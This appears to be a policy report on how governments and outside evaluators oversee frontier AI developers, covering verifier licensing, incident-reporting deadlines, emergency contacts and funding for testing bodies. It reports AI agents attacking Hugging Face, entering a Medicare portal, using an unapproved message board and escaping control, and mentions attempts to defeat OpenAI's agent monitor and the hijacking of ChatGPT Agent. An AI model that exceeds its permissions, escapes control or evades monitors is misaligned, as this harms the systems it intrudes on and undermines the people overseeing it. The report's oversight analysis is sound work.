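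Apollo Research may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to explain such limits publicly is an essential part of the deal. That right gives readers a fair idea of what might be missing, but it wouldn't help an official who needed the missing fact that day.

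Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was that they had improperly shared information in work with outsiders. The researchers therefore have a grievance, but they also saw the negotiations firsthand. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled auditors bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. The dismissals may also make other employees slower to volunteer concerns to an assessor.

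### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator is to check the monitoring too, and both send their reports to an independent committee of the board.

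The accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company picks its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Because the controls apply during training, the audits should cover unreleased models. The contract determines how closely the auditor examines them, and a company could satisfy the accord with a yearly audit. OpenAI counts its November assessments towards its commitments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

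| Arrangement | Who pays | What outsiders see | Unreleased models | Who learns of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI testing | Taxpayers | Models that the developer submits | Only if the developer offers them | The government and the developer |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's funders, with offices and equipment from Anthropic | Most internal systems | Yes | Anthropic, then the public |
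| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power, METR takes no fee | Agreed models, records and staff | Selected ones | OpenAI, then the public |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Whatever the contract allows | Yes, in principle | A committee of the company's board |

### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would make the private evaluator's access a legal right and add a duty to inform the government. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO's work would cover internal use as well as released models. A start-up without revenue would not need an IVO, however powerful its model.

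The developer would have to give the IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. Rep. Trahan's office summarises this as access "at any time", which is a little stronger than the text. The developer could impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to disclose any serious limit on its access in its report. A developer that obstructed the IVO could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

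At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. The department would receive the main findings and the IVO's opinion of the plan by day 30.

If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. If the IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 72 hours. An IVO that took the full 72 hours would have reported the attack after it was over, even if it had recognised the danger at the start.

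The IVO could recommend corrections but not order them. The bill requires the department to write rules on when correction is mandatory, and those rules might later give the recommendations more force. As the text stands, a developer that openly explained why it rejected a recommendation might break no rule.

The system would also start slowly. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once it licensed the first available IVO, developers would have up to a year to hire one. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, and the department took the full 180 days and licensed an IVO on the last of them, the largest developers would have until 28 August 2028 to hire one.

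### Independence and immunity

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources. The department would have to revoke the licence if that independence was compromised. GAO would report every year on whether the market for verifiers was competitive and independent.

The developer would still choose its IVO and, presumably, pay it. An IVO with only three or four possible customers would have a reason not to upset any of them. For a separate yearly compliance audit, the bill bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payments that depend on the result. It doesn't repeat those rules for IVOs, though the department could add them.

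The bill also gives an IVO a reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke the licence of an IVO whose verified models turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. An IVO might therefore report every doubt to protect its licence, which would make its serious warnings harder to notice.

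A licensed IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, not for destroyed property, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the harm resulted from wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small nonprofit probably could not afford to assess a model that might cause billions in damage. Bank examiners have similar protection, since the Supreme Court held in 1991 that the government was generally not liable for how regulators had supervised a failing savings bank. But those regulators worked for the public, whereas the bill would protect a firm that the developer had hired.

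### California's verifiers

California's earlier version of this idea was Senate Bill 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. As introduced, it would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models that developers chose to submit. A developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and protects the verifier instead, so injured people could still sue the developer.

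California's approach would encourage developers to take part without the need for a large enforcement agency, but it would also encourage them to look for the most lenient verifier. Newsom's November recommendations rely less on such incentives, because independent technical bodies would regularly test whether a developer could shut down its models.

Congress could end such experiments by passing the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on independent verification.

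### Could a private verifier replace a public supervisor?

The best argument for private verifiers is their expertise. METR and Apollo Research have already studied models inside the leading companies. A METR employee and a colleague from another nonprofit spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and in October they reported several new weaknesses in it. A new government team might take years to develop that expertise.

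Even these specialists struggle with the volume of material. METR's team had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said he lacked good methods for understanding what large groups of agents were doing. More time and access would help investigators, whoever employed them.

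Both private and public supervisors risk capture, in which they come to serve the firm they oversee. Commenting on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a reader pointed to a footnote acknowledging that companies could quietly leave the project at any time and that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. METR stands by its conclusions. Goodfire's position is even more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Public examiners can also become too lenient, as the Silicon Valley Bank review found, but the bank could not dismiss them over a harsh finding.

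A company can show a regulator its most sensitive material under legal protections that a private evaluator lacks, which may be why METR can't see Anthropic's privileged documents. A private evaluator is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

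METR and Apollo Research can publish their findings, but bank examiners normally can't. The public saw Silicon Valley Bank's supervisory records only after the bank had failed, when the Federal Reserve released them. Shearman's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* calls the release a "trove". Publishing a bank's weaknesses might start a run, but a critical report on an AI developer carries no such risk. There is a good case for publishing most of such a report, provided it leaves out details that would help an attacker.

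A resident official could call the agency within minutes of seeing something alarming. METR's researchers at Anthropic could in principle do the same, but they might first have to work out whether their confidentiality terms allowed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have a clear duty to report imminent danger, which is the Act's biggest improvement on current arrangements. But the Secretary would have to trust a private body's judgement or repeat some of its work, unless an official already knew the company well enough to assess the warning.

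Private verifiers could therefore do much of an examiner's technical work, but an official would still have to act on their findings. Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by having the Commerce Department assign each verifier and pay it from a levy on developers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, so the department could collect the levy the same way.

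## Contacts with firms and duties to report

A regulator with nobody inside a company needs some other way to learn about an emergency. One is a duty to report, which requires the company to send certain information by a deadline. Another is a working contact, somebody the regulator can call at night, ideally after both sides have practised together. An official who learns from a report that something went wrong last week can call the contact to ask whether it is still happening.

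Practice matters even between institutions that deal with each other every day. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review found that Silicon Valley Bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the discount window, the Fed's standing facility for lending to banks, in the year before it failed. The bank also lacked the collateral and procedures it needed. During the run, its managers knew whom to call but could not raise enough cash in time.

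### The reporting clocks

The table compares the main deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. Only the first and third applied at the end of 2026.

| Rule | Time limit | When the clock starts | Who receives the report | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident, or for the shorter limit discovers the risk | Office of Emergency Services, or for urgent cases a suitable authority such as the police | Yes |
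| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Unclear before release |
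| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, or for the shorter limit discovers it | Under Secretary for AI Security, or for urgent cases law enforcement | Yes |
| California's recommendations | 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk | Presumably discovery, as now | Presumably the Office of Emergency Services | Presumably, as now |

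Two other House bills would set longer federal deadlines. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, and the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) would allow seven.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the state's current limits. CalMatters reports the state's proposed 48-hour limit, and Al Bayan reports the 24-hour limit. New York's time limit starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The European code is voluntary, but the AI Act separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

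When a reporting deadline starts to run can matter more than how many hours it allows. Suppose an engineer notices on Monday that an AI agent has been sending suspicious traffic to another company, and her team confirms a break-in on Friday. New York's 72 hours might begin only on Friday. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would begin as soon as the evidence supported a reasonable belief, which could be Monday or Tuesday. Under New York's wording, a company could delay the deadline by continuing to investigate.

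Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that discovered an imminent risk to life would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, but it could wait until the 72-hour limit to tell the Commerce Department. Only the Commerce Secretary could use the bill's emergency power, and unless the agency passed the warning on, the Secretary might hear about the danger two days after it did. California's SB 53 has a similar split, although no official there has the power to order a shutdown.

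Shorter deadlines produce less accurate reports, because the people who understand an incident are also trying to stop it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly solve this by letting developers amend their reports. The European code does so by asking for a first report, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Even a first report with only the time, the model and the suspected victim would help an official decide whom to call.

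### Which incidents count

A short reporting deadline has no effect if the law does not count the event as an incident. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Mission Local). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes that did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI revealed the attack itself, though it had no duty to tell the state about its agents.

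SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control of a model, or the theft or alteration of its weights, only if the incident causes death or bodily injury. If someone stole the complete weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it caused death or injury, unless another reporting category applied.

Developers must report one category of incident even if no one is injured. It applies when a model deceives the developer to get around controls, the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents used a message board that the company had not approved, but a developer could argue that the agents were not deceiving it, or that their behaviour did not show the necessary increase in risk.

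The U.S. House bill removes the injury condition for both stolen weights and loss of control. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, although the bill doesn't define the phrase. New York's final law moved closer to California's on several key definitions, according to a law-firm analysis, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If New York's reporting duty keeps the injury condition, firms would not have to report an attack like the one in July to the state within 72 hours, or at all.

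Both California and New York ask whether an incident involved internal use of a model. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, New York's reporting form must cover four things: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. A firm could provide all four without saying whether the model was still running, which an official with an emergency power would need to know first.

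Governments can also learn about internal models before an incident. SB 53 requires developers to submit summaries of internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The FRONTIER Act would require similar summaries, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to any other schedule. Officials could use a quarterly summary to identify which models to worry about, but it would be little help during a three-day attack.

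### Nine days to find the agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to KQED, Hugging Face had spotted and stopped the break-in by itself several days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to find out that its agents were probably responsible, and about one more day to tell the public. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period. A law requiring notice within an hour of discovery would have saved only about a day, and the notice would still have come a week after the attack ended.

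A reporting deadline may still matter in the next case. OpenAI had strong reasons to be open in July, since the victim had already published its account and other people were looking for the attacker. A company that alone knew about an incident might prefer to investigate quietly for several weeks.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of it in August. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion.

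OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the intrusion, depending on which day in August it did so, and the government waited another 10 to 40 days to be notified. Whichever day it was, detection took longer than notification. But unlike in July, the delay in notification was long enough for a deadline to make a real difference.

The next table shows when each time limit would have expired in the two cases if the incident counted under the law and the time limit started when OpenAI knew its agent was responsible.

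| Time limit | Hugging Face, known on 20 July | Medicare, if known on 1 August | Medicare, if known on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (California's recommendations) | 22 July | 3 August | 2 September |
| 72 hours (RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act) | 23 July | 4 August | 3 September |
| 5 days (EU code, serious cybersecurity breach) | 25 July | 6 August | 5 September |
| 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 27 July | 8 August | 7 September |
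| 15 days (SB 53, AI Kill Switch Act) | 4 August | 16 August | 15 September |
| Actual notice | 21 July, to the public | 10 September | 10 September |

Under a 72-hour reporting limit, Australia could have heard about the intrusion between one week and more than five weeks earlier. The 15-day limit might have made no difference, because if OpenAI learned of the intrusion on or after 26 August, it could have waited until 10 September and still met the limit.

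These comparisons make the laws look more useful than they are, because none of the American ones would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 requires developers to report to California, and the FRONTIER Act would require them to report to the US Commerce Department. A developer could comply fully without telling the government whose portal its agent had entered. That government would need the information most urgently, since it would have to check what the agent had read or changed and whether the agent had left a way back in.

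### Finding the responsible developer sooner

If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that doesn't look for incidents never has to report them. The direct remedy is better monitoring, and embedded evaluators can check whether the monitoring works.

Contacts can also speed up detection. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as writing on 16 July that its attacker was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Only a few companies were likely to be running hundreds of capable hacking agents at once. An official with contacts at those companies could have given each of them the times and technical traces of the attack that afternoon and asked it to search its records. If OpenAI had answered by the next morning, officials would have known three days earlier whom to deal with.

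This would not have stopped the July attack, which ended on the 13th, but it could have been decisive if the agents had still been active in other companies' systems. It would work less well against someone running a downloaded model on rented computers, because no developer would have the records. A developer might also search badly or give a misleading answer.

In July, nobody in Washington had a power designed for such a request. The European Commission could now try an Article 91 request, but an American official would mostly have to rely on goodwill. Goodwill might be enough when every other developer wants to clear its name.

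Employees can also provide information when a company is slow or silent. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. California's report would extend the protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. But the law doesn't provide a contact who can take calls at night, and the attorney general's office would have to find someone to judge a technical warning.

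### Named contacts and secure channels

The FRONTIER Act contains a modest version of a contact list. Each large developer would have to give the Commerce Department the names and contact details of a first, second and third point of contact, and keep them current. The first would receive inquiries under the act. The department would publish the list of companies but not the names or details of their contacts. A developer that failed to file its statement could face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

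Three contacts are useful because the first person may be asleep or on a plane. But the clause doesn't require any of them to answer at night, understand the model or have authority to switch it off, so a company could name three lawyers. The bill also doesn't specify which official should call the contacts.

The list would cover only developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up that had trained a frontier model but had no revenue would have to report its incidents, yet the department might have no contact number for it. Even large developers would have a year after enactment to register.

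California already has a secure portal, run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents and developers can submit their summaries on internal use. The portal's page lists no contact person. In August, Newsom's administration told state agencies to designate "AI cybersecurity officers", Government Technology reported. These officers could become useful contacts for companies, though the order was mainly meant to protect the state's own systems and critical infrastructure.

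New York's new office will have two reporting channels, one of them for critical safety incidents (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A developer based outside the European Union must normally appoint a representative there whom the AI Office can contact about compliance. These arrangements establish points of contact, but they don't require anyone to be on call.

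Since November 2025, China's general cybersecurity rules have normally required network operators to report a serious incident to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. The Cyberspace Administration takes reports on a hotline, 12387. The rules concern damage to networks and data, so they would cover many AI-driven attacks but not every loss of control over a model.

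Security matters as much as speed, because a good incident report may explain how a model got past its safeguards. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The FRONTIER Act would limit access within the Commerce Department to staff who need to know. A portal could still be a poor choice during an attack, because an agent that had broken into the developer's network might be able to read the company's email or its draft report. The regulator and the developer would need a separate telephone line or messaging system that they had tested beforehand.

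The best-developed contacts are probably between technical staff. As CSIS notes, CAISI has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. People who have spent weeks testing a company's models will know which engineer to ask about an unusual result. But the agreements are voluntary and mainly cover scheduled evaluations, and a testing team has no authority to give orders when something goes wrong.

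The June suspension of Fable 5 showed that the US government could reach a developer on a Friday evening, but also that being able to do so guarantees little. A call between people who already trusted each other might have settled what the government wanted before Lutnick sent his letter. Anthropic's later promise to report significant jailbreaks quickly may matter more in practice than SB 53, which would not require developers to report a jailbreak that had hurt nobody.

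### Exercises

In June 2024 CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented emergency and explain what they would do at each stage. CISA held a second one in San Francisco that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents. In April 2025 a California bill, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, proposed a similar playbook for the state.

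Those exercises took place two years before the Hugging Face attack. They were useful preparation, but they dealt with security incidents involving AI systems, not with a developer losing track of its own agents. No government is publicly known to have rehearsed with a developer how to take its frontier model offline. Governments and companies may have done so privately, since they have good reasons not to publish the details.

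A useful rehearsal would start with an ambiguous warning late on a Friday. The official would have to find out which models were running, reach a manager who could restrict them and confirm that the restriction had worked. The developer would find out whether it could reach its cloud provider by phone. California's recommended tests of shutdown procedures and the drills in the British amendment could uncover some of the same problems, but neither is law.

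### The House caucus

In November, members of the House of Representatives launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to respond rapidly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. According to Lau and colleagues, it would draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out what caused an incident and inform Congress's response.

The caucus could be useful if companies and the administration gave conflicting accounts, as they did in June. Its members come from both parties, and a company that distrusted the Commerce Department might speak to them. But a caucus is an informal group of legislators, so it cannot issue subpoenas or order a company to do anything. An engineer may not be allowed to give a friendly representative information that a regulator could lawfully demand. The caucus's contacts also belong to individual members,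 so some would disappear when those members lost their seats.

### Across borders

Britain has no law that makes frontier developers report incidents to the government. If an American company's agent attacked a British hospital, the government would find out only if the hospital noticed or if the company or the American authorities passed on a warning. The Medicare case suggests how long that could take.

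Some of the necessary relationships already exist. The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain and Australia regularly publish joint warnings, so they know how to reach one another. Government AI institutes from several countries, including all three, also belong to an international network that has tested models together. Those tests have given technical staff some practice in working across borders, though mainly in comparing evaluation methods and not in responding to an emergency. A simple rule could use these contacts by requiring any authority that receives a report naming a foreign victim to tell that country's cyber agency within a day.

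Rival governments need a different arrangement. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue. An American official could use the channel to say that an attack on a Chinese power company came from an escaped agent and not from the US military. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether to believe this, knowing that the US could send the same message to cover up a deliberate attack. Sharing some technical evidence would make the message more credible but might reveal how to repeat the attack.

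A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on an existing line, but the Chinese minister declined the call.

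## Technical staff and money

A company's on-call contact can tell the government what the company believes about its model, but someone in government has to check it. In the United States, this is mainly the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) but kept it in the department.

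### What the testing bodies have

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. That brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

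UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, but that figure counts only the $10 million from Congress. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. UK AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AI Directory's *UK AI Security Institute model for government AI testing*. Given Transformer's staff ratio, CAISI probably has a few dozen people.

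The European Commission says its AI Office has more than 125 staff, but many work on other parts of the AI Act or on promoting European AI. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

| Body | Staff | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Probably a few dozen | About $15 million a year | Congress, plus a federal loan |
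| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff | Roughly $80–90 million a year | British government budget |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, only some on frontier models | No separate figure comparable with the others | EU budget |
| FDIC | About 6,000 at the start of 2025, before cuts | $137 billion in the Deposit Insurance Fund at the end of 2024 | Banks' premiums |
| Federal Reserve Board's supervision division | Nearly 500 in late 2025, with a plan to reach 350 by the end of 2026 | Part of the Fed's own budget | The Fed's income |

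The last row leaves out most of the Fed's examiners, who work for its twelve regional banks.

CAISI's staff work in small teams. They include software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and measurement scientists, according to the careers page of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer wrote in July that CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but by November the Associated Press was reporting departures.

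CAISI also has no permanent director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs CAISI as well.

### Why staff per firm misleads

The FDIC had about 6,000 people for roughly 4,500 insured banks, or 1.3 per bank. If CAISI has 36 people and there are a dozen frontier developers, it has three per developer. This comparison makes CAISI look better staffed than it is, because most of those banks are small, while every frontier developer resembles a very large bank. The FDIC also shares supervision of the banks with the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and state regulators.

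An AI regulator needs specialists in biology, hacking and the behaviour of AI agents even if it oversees only one company. A second company adds work but doesn't require new specialisms. The number of staff who can work on one emergency at once is therefore a better measure of staffing than the number of staff per company.

If an emergency needed ten specialists on duty around the clock, it would take 30 people working eight-hour shifts. That might be nearly everyone at CAISI, including those whose speciality is unrelated to the problem.

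### The first 72 hours

Within days, officials would have to reproduce the reported failure, read the company's logs, judge its proposed fix and draft an order that a court would uphold.

CAISI has experience reproducing failures. According to NIST, it worked with UK AISI to find security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies then described the improvements they had made. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's testers combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

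Full evaluations take longer. As a rough guide, CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 on 30 September 2025, 40 days after the model's release. That assessment covered many abilities, so reproducing one known jailbreak should be much faster.

Reading logs is harder. In the Hugging Face case, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If 30 analysts split these between them and spent one minute on each, every analyst would need about 39 hours, or 13 hours a day for three days. They would still have to examine what the agents had done to other computers. METR left much of that reading to AI agents.

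Officials can't safely read only the end of the logs either. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that a test may show a correctly booked flight but miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

When a developer fixes a problem by adding a filter, software can test it with 300 random attempts in minutes. If the filter blocks them all, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of similar attempts. But this is weak evidence that the filter would stop an attacker who invents a different approach, so testers also need time to attack it themselves. UK AISI has probably done more of this work recently than CAISI. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by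 UK AISI and none found by CAISI, although the companies decided what to include.

Neither institute has drafted an emergency order, because neither can issue one. At the Commerce Department, the lawyers who write "is-informed" letters work for the export-control bureau, while the people who can evaluate a model work for CAISI. According to S&P Global, the bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which is about 20 times CAISI's total funding.

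Under the FRONTIER Act, the lawyers and testers would have to work together. The department would have to apply any methods it had published for judging a risk, and each method would add to its work in a crisis, so an understaffed department might decide not to publish any.

### Pay, clearances and computing power

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty". Short stints may appeal to people who don't want to give up an industry career, but a regulator that relies on them keeps losing people who have just learned how a developer's systems work. A tester who expects to return to OpenAI in a year might also hesitate to recommend shutting down its model.

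The FDIC can set pay outside the ordinary federal scale, while CAISI mostly has to recruit with ordinary agency salaries. CAISI also hires only US citizens, though many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals.

Some of the work also needs a security clearance, because the June executive order classifies the process for choosing covered models. Clearances often take months, so an expert who volunteers on the first day of an emergency could test a public model at once but might not be allowed to see the intelligence that caused the alarm.

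UK AISI has priority access to British government supercomputers, which helps it test published models because officials can download and run these themselves. To test a closed model, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, normally depend on the developer's servers and permission. In May the Commerce Department removed the description of CAISI's voluntary agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

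If a developer switches off a model completely, officials can't test whether a fix works, so a shutdown order should leave a copy running for them. The FRONTIER Act would allow such an exception. The AI Kill Switch Act would make the company keep the weights, but it has no provision for giving officials a running copy.

### Testers and the White House

On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so CAISI kept testing foreign models at least for a while. But outsiders can't judge unpublished methods, and a court might give less weight to a test by a team that no longer publishes.

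In October the White House was planning to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

The move makes it easier for advisers close to the president to consult experts at short notice. Transformer found that several of these advisers had more influence on the decision to restrict Fable 5 than CAISI's tests, which had little. But critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress inconvenient findings. CAISI is also so small that losing three senior people could slow its testing.

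### What emergency money would buy

An AI regulator would not be rescuing a firm or its depositors, so it would need money for different things.

An AI regulator would most obviously need extra staff. Hiring 50 outside specialists at $3,000 a day for the 45 days that a provisional order can last would cost $6.75 million, or 45 percent of CAISI's funding for the year. Contracts signed beforehand would let them start on the first day. The FDIC signs such contracts with firms that help it run failed banks. An AI regulator would have fewer firms to choose from, and some of the best, including METR and Apollo Research, already work inside the companies they might have to investigate.

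Computing power is another expense, because officials might need to run thousands of tests in a weekend, perhaps on rented machines. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised computing power for official testing, which saves public money but makes the government dependent on the company it is testing. The Energy Department's supercomputers could help test models whose weights the government holds.

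If a hospital relied on a model to organise patient records, a regulator's order could leave its staff without a system they needed that night. The government might pay another developer to take over for a few weeks, but money alone wouldn't make the switch quick, because the hospital's software might need changes before it worked with a different model. The government would have to prepare in advance, perhaps by listing essential users and testing a substitute for each.

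Compensating the developer is the most expensive possibility and the hardest to justify. Paying a company for sales lost because its model was dangerous would make taxpayers pay for its poor safeguards. The case for compensation is stronger if the official was wrong. Officials who knew the government would pay for their mistakes might check their evidence more carefully, but fear of a multibillion-dollar bill might also stop them from acting when they should.

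A developer could already sue for compensation by arguing that the government had taken its property. It would probably struggle, because courts have often let governments stop dangerous activities without paying. If it won, the Treasury could pay from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for court judgments against the United States. But the case might take years, so the fund would do little for a start-up that ran out of cash within two months.

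### How quickly each kind of money can move

An agency can immediately spend any of its annual appropriation that it hasn't committed to salaries and existing projects. If it needs more, Congress normally has to pass another law. This arrangement is most likely to fail when Congress can't agree on a budget, as in autumn 2025, when parts of the federal government closed for 43 days. Federal law lets some staff keep working during a shutdown to protect life or property, but work on a preliminary warning about a model might not clearly qualify. The FDIC stays open during shutdowns because banks' premiums pay for its work.

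A levy on AI developers would give a regulator similar independence from the annual budget, but, like the FDIC's special levy after the 2023 rescue, it would raise money too slowly for a crisis. The European Commission already charges large online platforms for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation in the wrong kind of legal act, but the court let the fees stand temporarily. The AI Act has no such fee for model developers.

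A standing fund is fastest because the money is already there. In 2021, Congress created the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, a small fund for cyberattacks with $100 million spread over five years. The Homeland Security Secretary can release the money by declaring a significant incident, and CISA can then help victims investigate and repair their networks. The fund could pay to help victims of an attack by AI agents, but Congress did not design it to pay for testing the developer's model or replacing a service that an order had cut off.

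The best arrangement would probably combine these. A yearly levy could pay for permanent staff and slowly build up an emergency fund for the regulator. The fund could be far smaller than the FDIC's because it wouldn't have to guarantee bank deposits. Even $50 million would pay for seven deployments like the 50-person one above.

### Duties without money

The bills that would give officials emergency powers provide almost no money for using them, and the bills that would fund CAISI would not let it issue orders.

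| Bill | What the agency would do | Posts and hiring | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Issue emergency orders, license verifiers, review incident reports | An Under Secretary for AI Security, with no special hiring power | A fee covering only the cost of registration |
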